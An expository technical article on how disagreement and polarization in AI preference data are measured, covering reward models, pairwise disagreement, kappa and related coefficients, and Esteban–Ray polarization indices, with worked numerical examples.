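# Measuring polarization and disagreement in preference data from annotators, stakeholders and users

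## Preference data and the question of who disagrees with whom

Preference data record what people prefer or accept, as ratings, choices between two options, rankings, or votes for and against. AI companies use them to train and compare models, and researchers use them to study what people want from AI. The people who supply the data often disagree. Measures of disagreement and polarization show how large the disagreement is, whether it splits people into opposing sides, and whether those sides match anything else known about the people in them.

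Suppose 100 people read an AI model's response to a contested question, such as whether the state should allow assisted dying, and each rates the response from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (good). The table shows four possible distributions of the ratings.

| Distribution | Rating 1 | Rating 2 | Rating 3 | Rating 4 | Rating 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 3.0 |
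| C | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 3.0 |
| D | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1.4 |

A, B and C all have a mean of 3. In A everyone finds the response middling, in B opinions are spread evenly across the scale, and in C half the people reject the response outright while the other half find it good. Nobody in C holds the middling opinion that a mean of 3 suggests. The median doesn't reveal the split either, because by convention the median of C is halfway between its two middle answers, which is also 3. Yet a developer would have reason to react differently to each result. After A it might simply try to write a better response, whereas after C a change that pleases one half could well put off the other.

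The mean of D shows that most people dislike the response, but it doesn't show that ten people think the response is good. If 60 people had chosen 1 and the other 40 had chosen 2, the mean would also be 1.4, but the response would have had no supporters.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected real data of this kind by asking 100 people in the United States to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts, from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum harm). Participants rated requests that someone might send to an AI model, not the model's responses. Ratings varied most for prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the harm range, such as one asking which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, so their data contain more disagreement than an ordinary sample of requests would.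 A wide spread of ratings also doesn't show whether they resemble B or C.

### The forms of preference data

A rating scores a single item. An item is whatever people judge, such as a response, a statement, a rule or a survey question. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). In a pairwise choice, a person sees two options and picks the better one. Some interfaces also let people declare a tie, as the public comparison site Arena does, or say how much better the winner is. Lambert describes five-point and eight-point scales for this, but developers often reduce the answers to a win or loss before training.

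A ranking puts several options in order. In a vote, a person says yes or no to one item, as with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's response. These forms overlap. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) treats the thumbs-up vote as the simplest rating and the pairwise choice as the simplest ranking. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) mentions looser forms, such as a rating "between 7 and 9" or free comments that a language model could turn into a partial ranking.

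The form of preference data affects what a researcher can learn about disagreement. If the 100 people in the opening example could only vote for or against the response, and everyone who would have given it a 3 tossed a coin, A, B and C would each split about 50 to 50. Pairwise choices also lose information about whether a person finds either response acceptable, since someone who picks response X over response Y may find both fine or both unacceptable.

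Separate acceptability judgments let each person accept several responses or none, whereas a forced choice records a winner and a loser even when both responses are acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected separate judgments from 20 participants in Malaysia for *Hidden Consensus*. For each of 107 prompts, three of the participants judged three responses. On 85 of the prompts (79 percent), at least two responses were each accepted by at least two people. One example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which can be given as 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

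However, the 79 percent is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65 percent. If each participant had accepted each response independently with that probability, about 80 percent of prompts would have shown the same pattern. So the result supports the claim that people often accept more than one response, but it is not evidence that particular people consistently favour particular responses.

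The form in which annotators give feedback can also change their answers. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared annotators' ratings of single responses with their judgments of two responses side by side, and found the two inconsistent in 58 percent of 500 comparisons. It suggests that people attend to different qualities of a response when they see another next to it. Two datasets about the same responses may therefore show different amounts of disagreement only because one used ratings and the other used choices.

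### Who supplies the data

Much of the data comes from annotators, whom developers or researchers recruit to judge items for training or evaluation. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference datasets for the most popular language models. These annotators work from detailed instructions, and he leaves open whether they follow those instructions or their own values. Agreement among annotators may therefore partly reflect the instructions they share.

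Users supply preferences during ordinary use, by pressing a thumbs-up button or choosing between two chatbot responses. Nobody recruits them, and those who press the button may differ from those who do not. Developers and researchers can also consult stakeholders, those whom an AI system affects, about the rules it should follow. Some stakeholders cannot easily state a preference. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* names small children and non-human animals, and suggests that dedicated representatives might speak for them.

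Developers state some of their own preferences in published rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The behaviour of the finished models gives further evidence of these preferences, but it may not match the rules. Lambert points out that outsiders do not know exactly how the Model Spec shapes the collection of preference data, which makes it hard to check whether the company's annotators, rules and models all favour the same behaviour.

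### How a reward model treats disagreement

A reward model is a model that developers train on human preferences to score AI responses, and then use to train another model. Its training data usually consist of pairwise choices, and each record holds a prompt, the response that an annotator chose and the response that the annotator rejected. Developers pool the choices of all annotators and fit one score $r$ for each response. Under the most common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that someone prefers response $i$ to response $j$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

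$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wide gap gives a probability close to 0 or 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. If 75 of 100 annotators choose X over Y, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(75/25)$, or about 1.1. Because the formula has no term for the person choosing, it treats the 25 dissenting choices as random variation among judges who all share the same scores for X and Y. Lambert describes the assumption similarly, saying that each item has an underlying strength and that the observed preferences are a "noisy reflection" of it.

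For many tasks the assumption is reasonable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that when one response is clearly better, annotators disagree mostly through random error, and pooling their answers recovers the right one. The assumption becomes doubtful when annotators want different things. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each annotator a separate scale of value and averages their choice probabilities, which the reward model then has to fit with a single function. An average of 75% for X could mean that 75 of 100 annotators firmly prefer X and 25 firmly prefer Y, or that all 100 waver and each choose X about three-quarters of the time.

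Contested pairs are common in practice. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of responses. After excluding pairs on which the annotators reported only ties or slight preferences, the paper found that annotators favoured opposite responses in about 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent of those in HelpSteer2. Standard reward models trained on these data scored the two responses in a contested pair about as far apart as those in a pair on which annotators agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label instead of only the majority's.

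Some methods replace the single score. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) sorts them into two families. One learns a separate reward function for each group or person, and the other gives each response a distribution of rewards. Choosing between them requires knowing what kind of disagreement the data contain, because learning a separate reward function for each age group will achieve little if the disagreement is unrelated to age.

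### Three questions about disagreement

People disagree in B, C and D, but not in A. Whether there is more disagreement in B than in C depends on the measure. Two people picked at random are more likely to give different answers in B, but the average distance between their answers is larger in C.

**What shape does the disagreement have?** B is a broad spread and C is a split. The sociologists DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson drew this distinction in 1996, and *Understanding Polarization* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2017) builds on it. Opinions can be dispersed (diverse and far apart) without people gathering "into separate camps" with few others in between. Bramson and colleagues distinguish nine meanings of polarization that writers have used, one of which separates C from D. In both distributions, each side is unanimous and the two sides are as far apart as the scale allows. The sides are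 equal in size in C, but one outnumbers the other nine to one in D, which many people would hesitate to call polarized.

The table of distributions cannot show whether the disagreement follows known groups, because it gives the number of people at each rating but nothing about who they were. Checking this requires the individual ratings and some information about each rater, and many datasets lack both. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that preference datasets with several annotators per item seldom keep each annotator's labels. HelpSteer2 originally came out with only combined scores, and Zhang and colleagues needed its creators' help to release the individual ones.

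Even when a dataset describes its annotators, their traits may only weakly explain who disagrees with whom. Li and colleagues recorded their participants' education, politics, experience of online toxicity and much else. These traits accounted for 2.3 percent of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9 percent when the analysis included combinations of traits. Both figures are shares of the total variance, most of which arises because some prompts are plainly more harmful than others. The traits may explain a larger share of the disagreement about any one prompt, but the percentages do not show how large.

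### Groups and camps

A group is a set of people who share a characteristic recorded independently of their answers, such as age, country or party. A camp is a set of people whose answers are close to one another and far from those of others. Bramson and colleagues call these exogenous and endogenous groups. They find camps in a single set of ratings by looking for peaks in the distribution with a dip between them, then assigning each person to the nearest side of the dip. MultiPref is a simple example of data with groups, because crowdworkers and screened experts both judged each of its pairs, and their status was known before they answered.

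Groups can differ even when raters don't split into camps. Suppose half of the 100 people in distribution B are under 40, and the ratings divide as follows.

| Age | Rating 1 | Rating 2 | Rating 3 | Rating 4 | Rating 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 (50 people) | 15 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2.52 |
| 40 or over (50 people) | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 3.48 |

The average ratings of the two age groups differ by almost a full point. Twenty people still gave each rating, and both groups used every point on the scale. Five younger people gave the response the top rating and five older people gave it the lowest, so someone who saw only the averages might wrongly infer a conflict between generations.

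Camps can also exist without a difference between groups. If 25 younger and 25 older people stand at each end of distribution C, both age groups average 3, so a comparison by age shows no difference, although the 100 people could hardly be more divided. If instead all the younger people chose 1 and all the older people chose 5, the camps would be the age groups, but the overall counts would be the same.

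The two kinds of result also need different evidence. A gap between two age groups is a finding about age because the groups could have agreed. Camps that the analyst forms from the disagreement itself disagree by definition, so the analyst must show that distinct camps exist and that they would reappear if the same people answered again. Some would not, because annotators' answers partly reflect fatigue, unclear questions or the lack of a settled opinion.

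## Disagreement between two people drawn at random

Pairwise disagreement is the average distance between the answers of two people drawn at random. Let $p_i$ be the share of people who gave answer $i$, and $d(i,j)$ the distance between answers $i$ and $j$. The chance that the first person gave answer $i$ and the second gave answer $j$ is $p_i p_j$, so the average distance is

$$D = \sum_i \sum_j p_i\,p_j\,d(i,j)$$

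$D$ is zero when everyone gives the same answer. Beyond that, its value depends on the distance, which the researcher has to choose.

### Choosing a distance

The simplest distance is 0 for two identical answers and 1 for two different ones. $D$ is then the chance that two people differ, which equals $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$. Economists call this the fractionalization index and use it mostly to describe the ethnic make-up of countries. If a share $p$ of people say yes to a yes/no question, the index is $2p(1-p)$, because the yes can come from either person. It peaks at 0.5 when people split evenly and falls to 0.18 when they split 90 to 10.

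This distance ignores the order of a rating scale, so a 4 and a 5 differ as much as a 1 and a 5. The absolute distance $|i-j|$ takes the order into account, and $D$ becomes the mean difference. In distribution B, where 20 people gave each rating from 1 to 5, there are 25 equally likely combinations of two ratings. Their distances add up to 40, so the mean difference is 1.6. In C, half of all draws pair someone who chose 1 with someone who chose 5, so the mean difference is 0.5 × 4 = 2.0.

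Dividing the mean difference by twice the mean gives the Gini index of income inequality. The division makes little sense for ratings, because their zero point is arbitrary. If a researcher relabelled the scale in B as 0 to 4, the Gini index would rise from 0.27 to 0.40 even though nobody's opinion had changed. *Multidimensional Polarization Index and its Application* (Aleskerov and Oleynik, 2016) notes that Esteban and Ray's polarization index becomes the Gini index when one of its parameters is zero. Strictly speaking, it becomes the mean difference, since the formula doesn't divide by the mean.

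Squaring the distance makes large gaps count for more, and $D$ is then exactly twice the variance. To see why, let $X$ and $Y$ be two independent answers with the same mean $\mu$, and write $X - Y$ as $(X-\mu) - (Y-\mu)$. When we square this and take the average, the cross term averages to zero and each of the two squared terms averages to the variance. Variance is useful because it is the sum of a part within groups and a part between them.

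| Distribution | Same or different | Absolute distance | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (everyone chose 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (even spread) | 0.80 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| C (half chose 1, half chose 5) | 0.50 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| D (90 chose 1, ten chose 5) | 0.18 | 0.72 | 2.88 |

Disagreement on C is 25% higher than on B by absolute distance and twice as high by squared distance. Unordered answers, such as a choice among four responses, allow only the same-or-different measure. For ratings, the choice between absolute and squared distance depends on how much worse a big gap is than a small one. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes a dataset of rated AI responses, uses squared distance because a gap between 0 and 4 should count much more heavily than one between 0 and 1. Under squared distance, it counts 16 times as much. Rankings need their own distance, such as the share of option pairs that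 two people put in opposite orders.

### Small numbers of annotators

The formula for $D$ allows the second draw to pick the first person again. With $n$ people, this happens with probability $1/n$ and adds a distance of zero. Multiplying $D$ by $n/(n-1)$ removes the effect of these self-pairings. For the 100 people in B, the correction only raises $D$ from 1.6 to 1.62.

The correction for small samples makes a large difference when three annotators judge an item, as in many preference datasets. If they split two to one, the uncorrected formula gives 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.44, but two of the three possible pairs disagree, which is 0.67. Without the correction, datasets with few annotators per item appear to contain less disagreement than they do. If a large population were evenly split over a response, the true value would be 0.5, but the uncorrected figure would average 0.25 with two annotators,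 0.33 with three and 0.45 with ten.

### Correcting for chance

Researchers who collect labels usually report agreement instead of disagreement. They average the pairwise disagreement over all items to get the observed disagreement $D_o$, and the observed agreement is $A_o = 1 - D_o$. A raw figure of this kind can flatter the annotators, since two people who tossed a coin for every item would still agree on half of them. Most agreement coefficients therefore subtract the agreement $A_e$ that chance would produce, and divide by the largest value that the difference could take:

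$$\frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 when agreement is no better than chance, and negative when it is worse.

The coefficients differ in how they estimate $A_e$. Cohen's kappa compares two annotators and uses a separate share for each. If they call shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the items unsafe, then $A_e = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. Fleiss's kappa handles more than two annotators and pools all their answers into a single share $p$, which gives $A_e = p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If one annotator calls 10 percent of items unsafe and another calls 30 percent unsafe, chance agreement is 0.66 under Cohen's formula and 0.68 under the pooled formula. The lower value makes Cohen's kappa slightly higher for the same observed agreement, which partly offsets the disagreement that arises because one annotator is stricter than the other.

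Krippendorff's alpha brings the calculation back to pairwise disagreement. Replacing each $A$ with $1 - D$ turns the formula above into

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For yes/no answers, $D_e$ is $2p(1-p)$, the pairwise disagreement among all the answers in the dataset. Alpha therefore compares the average distance between two answers to the same item with the average distance between any two answers in the dataset. Menzner and Leidner (2026) show in *Multi-Label Agreement* that with yes/no labels and no missing answers, alpha differs from the pooled coefficient only in multiplying $D_e$ by the self-pairing correction $M/(M-1)$, where $M$ is the total number of answers. Alpha can also be computed with missing answers and with any distance, including the absolute and squared distances.

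Alpha can describe a set of items but not a single item. If the dataset contains only one response, the answers about that response are the whole pool, so $D_o$ equals $D_e$ and alpha is zero for B, C and D.

### The kappa paradox

Suppose two annotators judge 100 responses. Both call 90 of them safe. Each annotator also calls five responses unsafe that the other calls safe, and they never agree that a response is unsafe. Their agreement is 0.90. But each of them says "safe" 95 percent of the time, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and

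$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx -0.05$$

If they still disagree on ten responses but agree that 45 are safe and 45 are unsafe, agreement stays at 0.90, chance agreement falls to 0.50, and kappa is 0.80. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this effect in 1990, and statisticians call it the kappa paradox.

Low kappa despite high agreement is common in safety data, where one answer often dominates. In four of the prompt collections that *Code as a Weapon* (2026) labelled, at least 99 percent of the prompts ended up with the same label. Average agreement ranged from 0.85 to 0.99, yet Fleiss's kappa was slightly negative in all four. Kappa can also be undefined when agreement is perfect. When two annotators in *PairPref* (2026) marked all 400 of their items as valid, chance agreement was also 1, so the formula divided zero by zero.

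Critics of chance correction take such results as a sign that kappa defines chance agreement wrongly. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) reports the statistician Kilem Gwet's objection that the formula estimates chance agreement from all the answers, as if people had given every one at random. Green (1981), quoted in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022), had earlier complained that "chance has not been explicitly defined". Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, sets chance agreement for yes/no answers at $2p(1-p)$, which is small when one answer dominates. Another coefficient, PABAK, fixes it at 0.5.

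| Two annotators who agree on 90 of 100 responses | Kappa | AC1 | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 both safe, none both unsafe | −0.05 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 45 both safe, 45 both unsafe | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend AC1 based on a similar case. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether each randomized individuals or whole communities, and nearly all the trials randomized individuals. All three evaluators agreed on 84 percent of the trials. Kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. The 95 percent confidence interval for kappa ran from −1 to 1, so the data provided almost no information about its value.

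The main experimental evidence against kappa comes from *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022). More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could estimate how often two people agreed by luck from how often they agreed on a wrong answer. They then assembled the judgments into 384 sessions that varied in difficulty, in the number of answer options and in how far one answer dominated. True reliability (agreement minus lucky agreement) averaged 0.56, while raw agreement averaged 0.69 and kappa averaged 0.24. Across sessions, raw agreement explained 84 percent of the variance in true reliability, compared with 31 percent for kappa and alpha.

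This is a problem for kappa as a measure of accuracy on tasks with right answers. The implications for preferences are less clear, because the same experiment can't be done when people are saying which response they like and nobody can count the wrong agreements.

Defenders of chance correction reply that a low kappa in a lopsided dataset is a correct result. Kraemer and colleagues argued in 2002 that high reliability is very difficult to achieve when the things judged are nearly all alike. *PairPref* notes that agreement on the dominant category doesn't establish agreement on the exceptions. In the worked example, the two annotators never agreed that a response was unsafe, so a developer who wanted to use their labels to find unsafe responses would be right to distrust them.

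In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which uses of a rhetorical device in research papers they found annoying. AC1 was high because both found most uses acceptable, but kappa was low. Positive agreement, which is twice the number of uses that both marked divided by the total number of marks, was only 0.24 in one comparison and 0.27 in another. The low kappa therefore reflected disagreement about which uses were annoying, which the high AC1 obscured.

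AC1 has a worse problem, because it can be positive even when annotators answer independently of each other, as Menzner and Leidner point out. Two annotators who each flagged a random 5 percent of responses, without reading any, would score about 0.90, slightly higher than the pair in the worked example. Menzner and Leidner treat the coefficients as measures of different things, and recommend choosing one in advance and reporting it with the raw agreement and the share of each label.

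For the study of disagreement, raw pairwise disagreement should come first. Kappa and alpha measure how well answers distinguish one item from another, which depends on the mix of items as well as on the people. Adding a few hundred obviously unsafe responses to the worked example would raise kappa without making the two annotators agree any more on the original items. Raw pairwise disagreement also changes when the items change, but for any one item it measures only how often, or how far, people differ.

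### Agreement levels in preference datasets

Pairwise choices mostly avoid the paradox. Developers can randomize which response appears first, so each position wins about half the time and chance agreement is close to 0.5. If there are no ties, kappa is then twice the raw agreement minus one. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked experts which of two AI-written research reports they preferred overall. The experts agreed 71.4 percent of the time, and kappa was 0.428, as this rule predicts. Under the common labels of Landis and Koch, a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is "moderate". Landis and Koch acknowledged that their cut-offs were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, and the fact that two experts disagreed about 29 percent of the time is more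 informative than the label.

Other figures from 2026 vary widely with the question asked. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked whether an AI response violated a stated design requirement, and *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) used a comparison task it describes as objectively decidable. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) collected preferences between dialogues in dementia care, with ties allowed. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked which of two arguments was more persuasive. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) showed people an AI-written answer next to a real one from a question-and-answer site and asked which they would like or endorse.

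| Question | Source | Size | Raw agreement | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the response violate the requirement? | *EUDAIMONIA* | 180 cases, two annotators each | 86.7% | Cohen's kappa 0.73 |
| Which is better, on a task described as objective? | *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* | 100 pairs, three annotators each | 70% unanimous | Fleiss's kappa 0.71 |
| Which answer would you like or endorse? | Zhang, Xiang and colleagues | 400 pairs, 100 annotators each | – | Kappa 0.67 to 0.76 |
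| Which care dialogue is better? | *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | 400 pairs, three annotators each | – | Fleiss's kappa 0.52, alpha 0.59 |
| Which research report do you prefer overall? | Lv and colleagues | 5,651 pairs, at least three experts each | 71.4% | Fleiss's kappa 0.43 |
| Which argument is more persuasive? | *STATe-of-Thoughts* | n = 288 | 56.0% | Alpha 0.12 |

The table only partly supports the idea that people agree about rules and disagree about taste. The result for liking and endorsing doesn't fit, and the items differ as well as the questions. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each query, because their model would learn little from comparing a strong report with an obviously weak one. Experts choosing between two good reports will disagree more than experts choosing between a good one and a bad one. Within that dataset, kappa also varied by topic,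 from 0.35 to 0.50. The choice of distance affects the coefficient too. The same dementia-care votes give 0.52 when every difference counts equally and 0.59 when the coefficient takes account of the order of the answers.

Low agreement between people doesn't prove that they want different things, because people don't always make the same choice twice. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons after three days, they preferred the same response as before 68 percent of the time.

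Some published figures are high because the developers removed disagreement before measuring it. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators compared two responses on a six-step scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The reported kappa, which weights disagreements by squared distance, is 0.89. Before calculating it, the developers kept only the three annotations per item that agreed most with one another, and discarded items where even those three were more than two points apart. Suppose five annotators gave −3, −2, 2, 2 and 3. The filter keeps 2, 2 and 3, so a three-to-two split is recorded as near-unanimous. Wang and colleagues list the filtering among the reasons for the high figure. In the older *HelpSteer2*, the kappa for helpfulness was 0.47 in the first round of annotations and rose to 0.71 after the vendor's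 quality checks.

A developer might reasonably filter this way if outlying answers are mostly mistakes. Anyone studying disagreement needs the unfiltered answers, and preferably more answers per item. With three annotators and a yes/no question, the corrected disagreement about an item can only be 0 or 0.67. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, released a dataset in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses. Ten people form 45 pairs, enough to estimate roughly how much people disagree about each item.

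### Different patterns with the same value

Adding annotators improves the estimate, but it remains an average over pairs, and very different patterns of disagreement can have the same average. Suppose 90 of 100 people accept each of several hundred responses and ten reject it. Pairwise disagreement is 0.18 on every response. The ten might be different people each time, whose rejections look like occasional slips, or the same people throughout. Fleiss's kappa and alpha cannot distinguish these cases either, because they use only the number of people who gave each answer. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, describe a related problem in hate speech data, where standard agreement measures often miss systematic differences between minority and majority annotators.

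The same loss occurs within a single item. If 28 people rate a response 1 and the other 72 rate it 5, the mean difference is 1.61, almost the same as the 1.60 for the even spread in B. A developer who saw only these two numbers could not tell which came from the split and which from the even spread.

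## Polarization: people gathered into opposed camps

The mean difference gives no extra weight to answers that many people share. In 1994 the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed an index of polarization that does. They wrote about income, but economists and political scientists have since applied the index to political and religious divisions.

### Alienation and identification

Esteban and Ray start from the antagonism that one person feels toward another, which depends on alienation and identification. Alienation grows with the distance between the two people's positions, and identification grows with the number of people who share the first person's position. In *Polarization*, Duclos, Esteban and Ray (2004) explain that both are necessary because they are interested in organized unrest, such as strikes, demonstrations and revolts, and a person who is far from everyone else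 but alone cannot organize anything.

A measure of polarization must also account for the distance between clusters. Some researchers have used kurtosis, a statistic describing the shape of a distribution, to detect two clusters. Koudenburg, Kiers and Kashima (2021), in *A New Opinion Polarization Index Developed by Integrating Expert Judgments*, point out that kurtosis is −2 whether people split evenly between 1 and 5 or between 1 and 3.

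With $p_i$ again the share of people who gave answer $i$, let $y_i$ be the position of that answer on the scale. A person who gave answer $i$ feels an antagonism of $p_i^a\,|y_i-y_j|$ toward a person who gave answer $j$. The first factor is identification and the second is alienation. Adding this up over all pairs of people gives the index:

$$P_a = \sum_i \sum_j p_i^{1+a}\,p_j\,|y_i-y_j|$$

The exponent $a$ sets how strongly identification counts. When $a$ is 0, the first factor is always 1 and the index is the mean difference. When $a$ is 1, the split of 28 to 72 between ratings 1 and 5 scores 0.81 and the even spread B scores 0.32, so the index separates two patterns that the mean difference does not.

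The psychology behind the formula fits some preference data badly. Annotators who rate responses alone, without seeing anyone else's ratings, have no camp to feel part of. For their ratings, $a$ is only the analyst's choice of how much extra weight to give answers that many people share.

### The axioms and the range of the exponent

Esteban and Ray justified the formula with three axioms, each describing a change that ought to raise polarization. They also required that multiplying the sizes of two populations by the same number should never change which one is more polarized. The examples in the table place 100 people on a scale from 0 to 10.

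| Change | Before | After | Mean difference | Index at $a=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axiom 1: two small camps near each other merge at their midpoint | 60 at 0, 20 at 8, 20 at 10 | 60 at 0, 40 at 9 | 4.48 → 4.32 | 1.76 → 2.16 |
| Axiom 2: a middle camp moves toward the smaller extreme, which it is already nearer to | 50 at 0, 20 at 6, 30 at 10 | 50 at 0, 20 at 8, 30 at 10 | 4.68 → 4.84 | 1.74 → 1.82 |
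| Axiom 3: people leave the middle for the two extremes in equal numbers | 30 at 0, 40 at 5, 30 at 10 | 40 at 0, 20 at 5, 40 at 10 | 4.20 → 4.80 | 1.38 → 1.76 |

Only the first axiom separates polarization from pairwise disagreement. When the people at 8 and 10 meet at 9, they stop disagreeing, so the mean difference falls. The index rises because a single camp of 40 now opposes the camp of 60. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol (2025), in *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization*, prove that an index of this type satisfies the first axiom exactly when $a$ is greater than 0.

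Esteban and Ray allowed only values of $a$ above 0 and up to about 1.6. The third axiom sets the upper limit. Suppose $a$ were 2, and 20 people stood at each end of the scale with 60 in the middle. If five people moved from the middle to each end, the index would fall from 0.51 to 0.47, because the middle camp's loss of identification would outweigh the growth of the two extremes. An index that falls as the middle empties is a poor measure of polarization, so the axiom rules out values of $a$ this high.

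### Why B and D change places

The permitted range is wide enough to change the order of B and D from the opening example.

| Distribution | $a=0$ | $a=0.5$ | $a=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (even spread) | 1.60 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| C (half chose 1, half chose 5) | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| D (90 chose 1, ten chose 5) | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

C has the highest score in every column. B scores higher than D until $a$ reaches about 0.91, and D scores higher above that.

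When $a$ is 1, the formula multiplies each person's alienation by the share of people who gave the same answer. In B, each answer was given by a fifth of the people, so the total falls to a fifth of the mean difference. In D, the multiplier is 0.9 for the majority and 0.1 for the minority. The two sides contribute equally to the mean difference, so the average multiplier is 0.5 and the total only halves. It also halves for two camps of any other sizes.

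D therefore overtakes B because of a judgment that a person in a large camp adds more to polarization than a person in a small one. At $a=1$, each of the 90 gets nine times the weight of each of the ten, and the majority's antagonism toward the minority makes up 90 percent of D's score. This weighting may suit a study of whether a dominant camp could turn on a small one, but it is harder to defend in a measure of how divided 100 raters are over an AI response that nearly all of them dislike.

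The order also depends on how finely the scale divides opinions. The index treats a person who chose 4 as having nothing in common with a person who chose 5. If a researcher merged ratings 1 and 2 into 1.5, and ratings 4 and 5 into 4.5, B would again rank ahead of D at $a=1$, scoring 0.53 to D's 0.27.

Sliders make this worse. Suppose the two halves of C answered on a slider from 0 to 100, with ten people at each whole number from 0 to 4 and ten at each from 96 to 100. If we convert these positions back to the original 1-to-5 range, the index at $a=1$ drops from 1.00 to about 0.20, although hardly anyone's opinion has changed.

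### A wider family of indices

Under Esteban and Ray's theorem, alienation must rise linearly with distance. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol trace this restriction to the theorem's seemingly harmless assumption that the size of a camp can be any positive number, so that a camp could contain a fraction of a person.

If alienation grew with the square of the distance, the first axiom would fail whenever the merging camps could be arbitrarily small. In the table's example of that axiom, the large camp's average squared distance from the people at 8 and 10 is 82. After those people merge at 9, it is 81, so the merger slightly lowers alienation while it raises identification in the new camp. As the merging camps become smaller, the gain in identification shrinks faster than the loss of alienation, so the loss is eventually larger. The first axiom thus rules out any measure of alienation that curves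 upward with distance, and the second rules out any that curves downward, so alienation must be linear in distance.

If every camp has at least one person, the gain in identification cannot become arbitrarily small, and it outweighs the loss whenever the merging camps are close enough together. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol show that the axioms then permit any alienation function that starts at zero, never falls and never curves downward, for all $a$ up to about 1.6. With squared distance, the limit rises to about 1.9. A researcher can also drop an axiom that does not suit the subject. For example, if people hardly distinguish distant opponents from very distant ones, alienation should level off with distance, which violates only the second axiom.

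Crespo and Raventós-Pujol argue that the narrow family also ranks some societies wrongly. In a simple version of their example, a third of the population stands at each of 0, 1 and 2. Half of the middle third then moves to 0.1 and the other half to 1.9. Almost everyone would say that polarization has increased, since the centre is now empty, yet at $a=1$ the original index falls from 0.296 to 0.276. In their own example, the original index ranks the two distributions in the unexpected order for every $a$ of 0.3 or more, while using squared distance gives the expected order for every $a$ up to 1.6.

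Squared distance does not remove every such case. In a second example, where several camps collapse into two tight clusters, the squared version also gives the unexpected order once $a$ exceeds about 1.45. Squaring does not help with the slider either, where C's score still falls to about a fifth of its value. It changes how much the gap between the camps counts, but the measure still treats a person at 0 as having nothing in common with a person at 1.

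Duclos and colleagues address this problem more directly. They complain that the original index requires a population already sorted into camps, and replace the shares $p_i$ with a smooth density $f$, which is high where many people have similar positions:

$$P_a = \int\!\!\int f(x)^{1+a}\,f(y)\,|y-x|\,dy\,dx$$

Identification now depends on the density of answers around a person's position, which researchers estimate by spreading each answer over a small interval. If that interval is wider than 0.1, people at 0.1 add to the density around 0 and do not form a separate camp. The method suits sliders better than five-point ratings, and researchers still have to choose the width of the interval.

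The continuous index has its own axioms:

- Squeezing a single cluster toward its centre cannot raise polarization.
- If there are three similar clusters arranged symmetrically, squeezing the outer two cannot lower it.
- If there are four, sliding the middle two outward must raise it.
- Enlarging two populations by the same factor cannot reverse their order.

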